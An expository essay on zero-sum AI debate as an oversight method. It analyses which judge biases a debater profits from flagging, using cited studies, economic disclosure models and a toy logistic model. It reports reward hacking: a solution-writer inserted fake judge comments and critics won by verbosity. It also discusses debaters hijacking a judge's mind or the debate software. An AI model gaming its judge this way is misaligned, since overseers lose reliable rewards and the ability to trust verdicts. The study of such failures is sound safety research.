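# Judge biases that both debaters can use and judge biases that favor one answer in zero-sum AI debate

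## How a zero-sum debate works and where a judge's bias enters

AI debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, and the judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains from the verdict, the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that each debater would try to win by showing the judge what was wrong with the other's case. They assumed that a lie is harder to tell than to refute.

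Judges have biases that have little to do with whether an answer is true. Some trust the longer argument, some trust whoever spoke last, and some have made up their minds before the debate starts. A debater can exploit such a bias. Its opponent can warn the judge, but because a zero-sum debate rewards only winning, the opponent has a reason to do so only if the warning helps it win. Whether it helps depends on which debater the bias favors, and that depends on the rules of the debate.

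### Why train with a rival

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more frequent. The method needs raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues describe a series of tasks for which this gets harder. For the easiest tasks, a person can show the machine what to do, such as how to pick up a block. For harder ones, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize success, as with a robot doing a backflip. For still harder ones, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so the criticism itself needs to be criticized. Continuing this series leads to debate, in which two systems keep answering each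 other until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

The judge does not need to know as much as the debaters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), an announcement for general readers, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Jurors cannot redo the experts' work, but they may be able to tell which expert has the stronger argument.

### The five steps of the game

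In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater plays to maximize its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

The judge also needs instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest something like awarding the win to the debater who said the most useful true thing.

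"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of objections instead of listing all the considerations for and against the two places, and a debater who abandons that line admits defeat. If Alice had answered the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

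The judge's verdict is the training reward, so training makes each debater more likely to repeat whatever won. In one version that Irving and colleagues consider, the judge gives Alice a score *a* between −1 and 1, and Bob receives −*a*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to train a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times for each debate. Alice received the fraction of votes in its favor, *r*, and Bob received 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, which does not change the best strategies.

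After training, the system can skip the debate and perform only the first two steps, receiving a question and stating an answer. A user may therefore never see an argument, but what the judge rewarded during training will still shape the answers.

Judge bias enters here, as a regular tendency of the judge to be moved by something other than the evidence and the soundness of the arguments. Averaging eight votes smooths out much of the error of an erratic judge, but if the judge prefers long answers, all eight votes lean the same way, and the debaters can learn that pattern in training. An AI system can then learn to win through the judge's errors instead of by being right, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained a solution-writer with no opponent.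 It began inserting remarks that posed as someone else's comments on its work, including the judge's, and about 90 percent of its answers contained such remarks by the time training was 30 percent complete.

Supporters of debate recognize that it depends heavily on the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the argument a developer could make that a system trained through debate is safe. One stated assumption is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

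### Three arrangements, and a comparison without a rival

Researchers have set up the game in different ways, and the main difference lies in who decides what each debater defends.

When answers are assigned, the experimenter decides which answer each debater defends. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, took detective stories with known solutions and had one AI debater accuse the culprit while the other accused an innocent suspect. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and gave each debater one statement from the pair. Assigning answers makes results easy to count, because exactly one debater defends the truth and every verdict is either right or wrong. However, it also forces the other debater to argue for a falsehood.

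In the training that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater picks its own answer rather than being assigned one, and both may pick the same answer. They stress that neither has to lie, unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied a form partway between assigned and chosen answers, which they called open debate. One debater defends the answer it would have given if asked directly, and the other gets the opposite answer. They left the version in which both debaters choose freely for future work.

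The last arrangement gives the two systems different jobs. One writes a solution, the other criticizes it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues trained systems this way in 2026, and their results show the critic's reward outweighing its instructions. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to serious flaws. But its reward was 1 − *r*, which rises only when the judge turns against the solution, whether or not the solution is right. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way.

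In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and both sides can win, so the game is not zero-sum. The critic is closer to a second examiner than to an opponent. The paper's results on helpful critics therefore do not establish how a critic would behave if it were rewarded only when the other side lost.

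Researchers study what the opposing debater adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. The judge can usually question this consultant, but nobody argues against it. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. They meant this to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback, where the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that this condition is rather easy to beat, because the consultant argues for a falsehood half the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore preferred open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. Both forms are useful for studying judge bias, because a consultant can exploit every weakness the judge has and there is no opponent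 who could gain by pointing this out.

### Whom a bias helps

For a zero-sum game, it is more useful to sort biases by who benefits from them than by their causes, which is how psychologists usually sort them. The vacation question can serve as an example.

Suppose the judge takes figures on rainfall and exchange rates for a sign of expertise, relevant or not. Alice can supply such figures in favor of Alaska and Bob can supply them in favor of Bali. This is a style bias, a weakness for a way of arguing whichever answer it serves. Liu and colleagues tested four of them on human judges:

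- verbosity bias, a preference for longer arguments even when the extra words add nothing;
- pro-jargon bias, a readiness to hear technical or legalistic language as a mark of rigor;
- anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever information came first;
- fallacy oversight, the failure to notice faulty reasoning such as a false choice between two options.

They could attach each device to the case against the culprit or to the case against the innocent suspect, which makes these style biases. A style bias is also a shared bias when both debaters can exploit it equally well. Self-play, in which one model argues both sides, makes this likely because the debaters are equally skilled, but it doesn't guarantee it because they also need the same opportunities to exploit the bias.

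A tired judge who sides with whoever spoke last has a role bias, which helps the debater who holds a certain place in the debate. Irving and colleagues foresaw that speaking order might matter but didn't know which place it would favor, and the evidence since is mixed. In the detective debates, human judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent of the time when that debater spoke second. Because there were only two suspects, the first speaker won about six debates in ten whether or not they accused the real culprit. However, the study used only four stories and fixed the order within each, so some of the effect may come from which suspects happened to go first. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with an AI judge and questions of opinion. When debaters spoke in turn, the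 second had a significant advantage. The second speaker can reply to the first speaker's closing argument and then gets the last word.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether speaking order affects judges and found no significant difference in accuracy between debates where the debaters took turns and debates where they made their statements simultaneously. But accuracy is a poor measure of a preference for the second speaker. If the true answer comes second about half the time, the preference makes some verdicts wrong and corrects others, so average accuracy may hardly change.

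Finally, suppose the judge has wanted to see Bali since childhood. Bob starts ahead, however well either side argues. This is an answer-favoring bias. Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around it, sorting judges by what they believed before the debate. For instance, a person who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will more readily accept that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Irving and colleagues had raised a similar worry about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether you already accept its conclusion.

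A judge's weakness can move from one of these classes to another when the debate's rules change. A preference for long arguments is the clearest example. In the 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, the instructions limited both debaters to 100 words a turn, so this preference could have little effect. If both debaters had unlimited space, either could exploit it, but if only one did, it would become a role bias in that debater's favor.

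Something like this happened in early runs when Kenton and colleagues trained their critic with no limit on the length of its critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for verbose answers. The solution-writer had no word limit either, but the bias still favored the critic. A plausible reason is that a longer critique can hold more objections, while a longer solution also offers more to object to. The researchers restored the balance by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, but this left it less room to explain a subtle error.

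The rules of a debate can also favor particular answers. In a small 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues had two debaters take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which had to choose between the true digit and a false one. The lies that succeeded tended to be 8s and 9s, and it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The researchers suspected that the cause was a rule allowing debaters to reveal only pixels with ink in them. Under that rule, an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

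A debater flags a bias by telling the judge that it is at work, in order to weaken its effect. In a debate of 100 words a turn, every word about the judge's habits leaves one fewer for Alaska or Bali. A debater that plays only to win will still flag a bias when the warning weakens its rival's case more than its own. Which biases does a debater gain by flagging: those both sides can use, those that favor a particular place in the debate, or those that favor one answer?

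## The view that a rival will expose manipulation

Supporters of debate would answer that a debater gains by flagging any bias its rival exploits. If Alice is winning because of a trick, Bob has every reason to tell the judge. This answer draws on the claim underlying Irving and colleagues' whole proposal, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that training will approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both debaters would then try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

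### Why refuting a lie should be easier than telling one

A debater who lies has to defend every part of a false account, while the opponent needs to find only one error in it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below one million, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many of them are below 500,000, which fixes how many are above. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points out which. They repeat this with the half Bob picked, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and check whether that one number is prime, yet Alice cannot win with a false total.

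The same reasoning supports the theorem that a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to settle every such problem.

Irving and colleagues also tried the idea informally with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says the photograph shows a cat and marks where its green eye is. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice draws a narrow box and replies that grass would leave some green above or below it. Bob then needs another lie to explain why there is no green there. Irving and colleagues found it extremely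 difficult to lie in this game, but they left formal tests for later.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, it was right 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent if it did not. Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit.

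### From lies to manipulation

In all these games, a lie eventually leads to something the judge can check, such as a pixel or a prime. But manipulation need not involve a false statement. Alice's figures on exchange rates may be accurate and still sway the judge for no good reason.

Irving and colleagues discuss the extreme case of a powerful system that tries to take control of the judge's mind through text. They doubt that a single short sentence could do this. If the rules keep statements short, Alice's attack would take several turns, and Bob could win by pointing it out between them. They apply the same reasoning to a system that breaks into the software running the debate, but it fits their example less well, because the break-in lets both debaters win forever and it isn't obvious why Bob would report it.

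To reward exposure, they suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behavior once the other debater has revealed it, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. Bob would only have to show that Alice misled the judge about Alaska, not that Bali is the better destination. Exposing one of Alice's arguments as misleading would be enough, however many it had made. But Irving and colleagues caution that if Alice makes one moving point and one weak point, and Bob shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

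Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest and concluded that it would make matters worse. Nobody can give the judge a definition of honesty in advance, so two debaters with a common reward could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. A debater has a reason to look for the flaw only if it gains from the other's failure.

### What economists found about opposed advisers

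Economists had examined a similar hope three decades earlier. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who know the facts but want to influence the decision. In their model, these parties may keep quiet or speak vaguely, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they report, so a lie would be caught. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, gives the example of a seller who truthfully reports that a product meets one standard but does not mention that it fails a stricter one.

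A sophisticated buyer will notice the omission and assume the worst. If the buyer also knows what the seller wants and what there is to disclose, one seller may be enough to inform the buyer, in which case competition adds nothing. A naive buyer draws no conclusion from the omission, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect such a buyer. For example, two sellers whose products both fail the stricter standard can both avoid mentioning it.

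The result changes when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the vacation debate turns on how many days it will rain in Bali, and the records show 12. Alice, who is arguing for Alaska, wants the judge to believe a high number, and Bob wants a low one. Alice can truthfully say "at least 10" and Bob "at most 15." If the judge settles on 14, Bob does better by producing the exact record, and if the judge settles on 11, Alice does. The only estimate that neither of them gains by correcting is 12. The judge can therefore reach it without knowing anything about the weather or suspecting anybody's motives. Gentzkow and Kamenica's requirement is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

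Later work suggests that the parties don't need to be able to prove everything they say. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that surprisingly little proof is enough when the decision-maker knows that the speakers want opposite things. According to *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), consulting opposed parties publicly and one after the other, much as a debate does, leads to the same outcome for everyone as if all the facts were known. This procedure also resists collusion between the parties.

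These models concern missing information, which is a different defect from judge bias. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) comes closer to judge bias. It models a civil trial in which both sides pay to collect evidence and then show the jury only what helps them. The jury mistakes this selection for a random sample, and it already leans toward one side when the trial begins. It still reaches the right decision as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. Botelho explains the model as a jury estimating how often a coin lands heads, where heads favor the plaintiff and tails favor the defendant.

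The bias disappears in the following invented example. The coin is fair, each toss costs 1/400 of the sum in dispute, and the jury starts as if it had already seen 12 heads and 2 tails. Each additional head moves the jury's estimate less than the one before, so the plaintiff stops paying for tosses sooner than the defendant does. The plaintiff presents about 38 heads and the defendant about 48 tails. Including the tosses the jury started with, both totals are about 50, and the jury's estimate is correct. But if the jury starts with 60 heads, the plaintiff does best to present nothing, and the defendant stops while the estimate is still near 55 percent heads.

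Another kind of bias can persist no matter how much evidence the two sides present. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) replaced the jury's head start with a bias that multiplies the weight of evidence, and let the scale of an argument affect how jurors perceive it. With these changes, competition did not remove the bias and could even strengthen it. In the coin example, a jury with no head start that counts every head twice ends up at two thirds, because both sides still find it worthwhile to present equal numbers of heads and tails.

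### Four conditions for exposing a trick

Bob has a reason to expose Alice's trick, and a chance of success, if four conditions hold:

1. The trick helps Alice at Bob's expense.
2. Bob notices it.
3. The judge responds to the flag by giving the trick less weight.
4. Bob gains more from the flag than it costs.

In the economists' example, any trick that causes a mistake about the rain hurts either Alice or Bob. The conditions can evidently all hold at least sometimes, since debate reduced judge hacking when Kenton and colleagues trained models with it.

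Whether Bob notices manipulation depends first on how able it is. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger, it may lie in ways Bob can't refute. Self-play removes this gap in ability. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier turns, which should make deliberate lies trivial to discover. Refuting them would still not be trivial, because Bob would have to convince a judge who can't see those computations. If both debaters become honest during training, they may also forget how to catch lies for lack of practice, and one of them can then win for a while by lying again.

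Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of whether a rival notices errors. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer then argued for its solution unopposed. In debate, the same stronger model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic could contribute only its ability to check the solution.

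Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked something out for themselves instead of repeating what they were told.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in judge's score, debate against consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
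|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic, and the rate at which they approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than a judge who had seen only the problem and the solution, so debate did not help. The stronger model could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairings, so that advantage alone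 was not enough. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt, and a simpler one reduced the first pairing's gain from 14 points to 7.3.

This supports the optimistic view only in part. With five pairings, the result is at best a well-supported hypothesis. In both failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge also checked less, so we can't tell which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train anyone to fool the judge. Their critic looked for bugs and broken rules, and a critic that is good at this may still be poor at noticing when a confident tone is persuading the judge. In the three successful pairings, their judges reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent check. Rebuttals might matter more against a system that has learned to explain criticism away, but this hasn't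 been tested.

The failures also show that Bob's warning may not help even when he gives one. With a critic present, the smaller gpt-oss model mostly stopped checking and summarized the dispute as if it were testimony. A judge like this may treat a valid warning as just another opinion. *Adversarial decision-making* (2016) finds a related problem in a model of courts that choose between two opposed interpretations of the same evidence. These courts tend to favor the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which interpretation is more likely, or as evidence accumulates.

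The judge can easily check a warning such as "Those rainfall figures are for January, and the trip is in July," which is the kind of fact Milgrom and Roberts had in mind. A warning about the judge, such as "You are impressed by figures," is harder to act on, because the judge has no record to consult and may not want to believe it. The economic argument is therefore strongest when Bob can restate a complaint about the judge's bias as one about something Alice said.

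The last condition is that flagging manipulation must gain the debater more than it gives up, most obviously space. Under the punishment rule that Irving and colleagues propose, a successful flag might win the whole debate, which could easily justify the space. If the judge merely discounts one argument, the debater may do better to use the words elsewhere. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that disclosure costs can also undermine competition. When it is costly to disclose verifiable facts, one party may have less reason to disclose them the more another party does. Under some conditions, an additional adviser leaves the decision-maker worse off.

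### Weaknesses that no reply can undo

Critics of debate object that the central claim assumes the judge can still listen to Bob after hearing Alice. They compare the danger to a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets an incoming message take control of the computer that receives it. A second message that accurately describes the attack is then useless. If human judges have a similar weakness, it makes no difference how well Bob can explain it.

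Bob could ask the judge to stop reading Alice's statements before the attack is complete. But a debater who is about to lose would have reason to make the same request, and the judge could not safely ask Alice to respond. One suggestion was that the judge should stop reading and give the accuser a 25 percent chance of winning. This discourages false alarms from debaters whose chances are better than that. But an attacker then wins three times out of four even when its rival catches it, whereas an honest debater in an even contest wins only half the time. Changing the percentage doesn't help. Below 50 percent, an attacker who is caught still does better than an honest debater in an even contest, and at 50 percent or above, any debater who is behind gains by raising a false alarm.

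Defenders of debate replied that the judge should keep reading and require Bob to make its case in words, by pointing out flaws in what Alice has said. If Bob succeeds after some back and forth, Alice loses. This removes the temptation to end the debate early, but it works only if exposing an attack is easier than carrying one out, which is the claim in dispute. When critics asked for reasons to believe that claim, the defenders had little to add.

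The objection matters less for ordinary biases, such as a preference for long answers or technical words, because a judge with those biases can still take in a warning. For the extreme case, Irving and colleagues suggest short statements, and they hope that early attacks would leave traces, such as a debater suddenly winning whenever it speaks first. They concede that this would not catch a system that escapes through its first successful attack. They also note that debate could be safe either because the debaters stay honest throughout training or because the rival corrects any sudden turn to dishonesty. If it is safe only because the debaters have stayed honest, it probably would not withstand a large and sudden change in their behavior.

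## The view that the incentive reaches only biases that help one side

Even with an ordinary bias, Bob has a reason to complain only when it helps Alice at his expense. Whatever Alice gains in a zero-sum game, Bob loses, but if both debaters impress the judge with figures equally well, neither gains an advantage. One objection to debate is therefore that competition may expose only the biases that give one debater an advantage.

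### The argument in steps

The objection rests on the rules of the game and on an assumption about how judges respond to warnings.

1. A debater's only reward is its chance of winning.
2. It therefore flags a bias only when the flag improves that chance.
3. Bob's flag does so only if it weakens Alice's case more than Bob's own, by enough to make up for the words it uses.
4. When both debaters exploit a bias equally well, a warning about it weakens both cases equally. Whoever gives the warning has spent the words for nothing.
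5. When the judge leans toward one answer, the debater defending that answer wants the leaning to stay. If nobody defends another answer, or if the judge ignores whoever does, nobody profits from correcting it.
6. The incentive therefore covers only biases that give one debater an advantage that the other is able to take away.

The argument may hold even if debaters start out flagging biases, whether out of honesty or because they are instructed to, since training could change this behavior. When Kenton and colleagues trained models with misaligned instructions, the training rewards overrode the instructions and accuracy still rose. Rewards could override good instructions too. If debaters won less often when they warned the judge about biases, training would probably remove the habit.

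The claims about shared biases and about leanings are more open to dispute. A small model helps to show when they hold.

### An illustrative model

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Alice argues for Alaska and Bob argues for Bali. Everything that moves the judge toward Alaska adds to a score, and everything that moves the judge toward Bali subtracts from it:

score = *e* + *sA* − *sB* + *b*

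Here *e* is the strength of the evidence for Alaska over Bali, *sA* and *sB* are the effects of Alice's and Bob's style, and *b* is the judge's leaning toward Alaska. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), turns the score into Alice's probability of winning. A score of 0 gives Alice a 50 percent chance, a score of 1 gives 73 percent, and a score of −1 gives 27 percent.

Suppose the evidence favors Bali, with *e* = −1. Without any bias, Bob would win 73 percent of the time. Bob can flag a bias, which removes a fraction *f* of it. But flagging uses words Bob could have used to talk about Bali, which adds *c* = 0.2 to Alice's score.

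| Bias | Fraction the flag removes | Alice's chance if Bob stays silent | Alice's chance if Bob flags | Bob's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alice has an effective style (*sA* = 1.5, *sB* = 0) | 0.5 | 62% | 49% | Flag |
| Both have an equally effective style (*sA* = *sB* = 1.5) | 0.5, on both sides | 27% | 31% | Stay silent |
| The judge leans toward Alaska (*b* = 2, no style effects) | 0.25 | 73% | 67% | Flag |

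Flagging the bias helps Bob when the fraction of the bias it removes, multiplied by the advantage the bias gives Alice, is greater than what he loses by using words on the flag. If only Alice has an effective style, the flag reduces her advantage by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, well above the 0.2 Bob loses. If both have one, style gives Alice no advantage for the flag to reduce. Even a flag that removed the judge's bias completely would then raise Alice's chance to 31 percent, because Bob would still have used words on it.

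Alice has no reason to give the warning either, since with the same penalty its own chance of winning would fall from 27 to 23 percent. Neither debater gains by giving up the figures alone. If Bob stopped using them while Alice continued, Alice's chance would rise to 62 percent, and a warning from Bob would then lower it only to 49. Training would therefore teach both debaters to use figures without warning the judge about them. In this formula the two style effects cancel, so the verdict is the same as it would be on the evidence alone, although a real judge distracted by both sides may weigh the evidence less well.

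The incentive also fails when the advantage is small. Suppose Alice's style is worth 1.5 and Bob's is worth 1.2. The judge's weakness helps Alice, but halving both effects would gain Bob only 0.15, which is less than he loses by flagging the weakness. In this example, Bob would flag it only if Alice's advantage were greater than 0.4.

The result for shared biases depends on the judge applying the warning to both sides. Suppose instead that Bob calls Alice's exchange rates irrelevant, and the judge discounts Alice's figures by half but not Bob's. Alice's chance falls from 27 to 18 percent. Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's figures, which brings its chance back to 27 percent. Each debater does better by complaining, whatever the other does, so both complain and the judge discounts both sides' figures by half. Two debaters who exploit the same bias may therefore expose each other,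 as long as each can attack the other's use of it without discrediting its own.

Some biases are easier than others for a debater to criticize without weakening their own case. Bob can dismiss an exchange rate as irrelevant without making the judge doubt his rainfall figures. It is harder for him to criticize Alice's confident tone while sounding just as confident himself.

### What the detective debates add

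Liu and colleagues analyzed the verdicts in their detective debates with a similar formula. Its constant represented how readily judges sided with the first speaker when neither side used a rhetorical device. Another term was +1 when the first speaker used a device, −1 when the second speaker did, and 0 when neither did. Across 369 judges, a device used by one side shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2 points).

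In the illustrative model, a shift of that size corresponds to a style effect of roughly 0.35, much less than 1.5. If a warning still carried a penalty of 0.2, Bob would have to remove more than half of the effect to gain anything. So a style that helps only one side may be too weak for the other debater to gain by flagging it. It could still matter in training, where a small but regular advantage makes a style more common.

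The effect could be larger or smaller in other debates. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates in which the device had moved at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and had moved none away, which may have favored strong effects. But they also told the debaters which devices to use, and a debater trained against a particular judge might find more effective ones.

They also asked the judges, after the verdict, whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. Only 30 percent identified the side correctly. These judges chose the biased side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. This 15-point gap is larger than the average effect of the devices, so a successful warning may not fully explain it. Some judges may have found a side unconvincing first and called it biased afterward.

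The opponent in these debates also never mentioned the device, because the researchers created each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal and leaving the other side's turns unchanged. Judges rarely detected the device, which suggests that an opponent could point out something most of them had missed. But the experiment didn't test how much a judge would discount the device after the opponent pointed it out. It also didn't test whether the judge would become warier of both sides, since only one side used a device in each manipulated debate.

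### Who loses from a leaning

When answers are assigned, an opponent can profit from correcting a judge's leaning. Suppose the judge has dreamed since childhood of visiting Alaska, not Bali. In the model, this leaning reduces Bob's chance of winning from 73 to 27 percent, so he has plenty to gain from correcting it. Flagging the leaning benefits him if it removes more than a tenth of it. The one-sided style did less damage, and a flag had to remove more than 13 percent of its effect to benefit him.

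Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show more generally how the zero-sum rule gives the debaters opposed interests. In their simplified game, each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1, and the judge ends the debate with an estimate. A debater's payoff is the distance from the estimate to its rival's answer, minus the distance from the estimate to its own. Any change in the estimate therefore either helps one debater and hurts the other or makes no difference to either.

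For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how likely it is to rain in Bali on a given day. Alice answers 0.7 and Bob answers 0.4. If a bias puts the judge's estimate at 0.6, Alice is ahead by 0.1. Bob wants to correct the estimate to 0.5, because that would put him ahead by the same amount. But if the bias is strong enough to put the estimate at 0.9, Alice is ahead by 0.3, and moving the estimate down to 0.8 leaves her lead unchanged. Bob gains only if the correction brings the estimate below Alice's answer. So under this scoring rule, a modest correction to a strong bias may gain Bob nothing, whereas in the logistic model every reduction in the bias improves his chances.

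Bob can have a reason to correct the judge without being able to correct the judge enough to win most debates. With *b* = 2, a flag that removes a quarter of the leaning lowers Alice's chance only from 73 to 67 percent. Bob becomes the favorite only if the flag removes more than 60 percent of the leaning. In training, Bob's improvement from 27 to 33 percent is enough to teach him to flag the leaning, but Alaska still wins two debates out of three, so the system still learns that Alaska is the better answer.

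A leaning may also be harder to remove than a weakness for figures, because Alice can work to strengthen it. Irving and colleagues expected that the best debate strategies would include trying to influence the judge's belief bias. They thought this would help if such a bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. Bob might remind the judge that a childhood dream is a poor guide to the weather, and Alice might reply by describing the northern lights. If Alice restores as much of the leaning as Bob removes, they have used up part of the debate without changing how far the judge leans.

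The judge may also fail to respond to good criticism. When Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a critic to convince the judge, the critic learned slowly, and they suspected that the judge's decisions were too noisy and too hard to change. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate and considers the difficult case in which nobody knows where the errors are. In that case, Bob may not know what to flag.

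Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that some debates might be so biased that no number of honest arguments would convince the judge. They show that this cannot happen in their simplified game if the debate is long enough, because either debater can reveal every fact the answer depends on. But they assume that the judge draws the correct conclusion from whatever the debaters reveal, so the result applies only to judges who lack information and doesn't cover judges who resist it.

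Bob can have reason to stay silent even when a warning would work. If the warning removes a quarter of the judge's leaning, it gains Bob 0.5, so he should say nothing about the bias if the warning would also set him back by more than that. This could happen if the judge takes offense at the suggestion of bias, or if Bob has an especially good argument for Bali and no room for both. Bob would then do better to try to outweigh the leaning with evidence.

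Bob may also have reason to complain about biases the judge doesn't have. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because a risky move might win and the size of a defeat doesn't matter. A debater who is losing on the evidence could likewise accuse the judge of favoring the other side and hope the judge overcorrects. A judge who hears this accusation from every losing debater has good reason to ignore it, which makes honest warnings less effective too.

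Some cases remain in which neither debater defends the answer the judge undervalues. If Hawaii is the best destination but the judge irrationally dislikes it, neither a debater assigned to Alaska nor one assigned to Bali will challenge that dislike. Something similar can happen when debaters choose their own answers and both choose the one the judge favors. In Kovařík and Carey's game, debaters who give identical answers both get a payoff of zero whatever the judge believes, so neither gains from changing the judge's mind.

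### Why competing firms may not educate customers

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows how firms can leave customers' mistakes uncorrected even when advertising is free and competition is intense. Shapiro had argued in 1995 that competition would prevent this, because a firm could win customers by telling them what its rivals' products really cost. Supporters of debate expect Bob to tell the judge about Alice's tricks for much the same reason.

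Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests who don't think about extras when booking end up spending $20 on things like parking and room service, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, at which Hilton breaks even. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for a room and nothing for extras.

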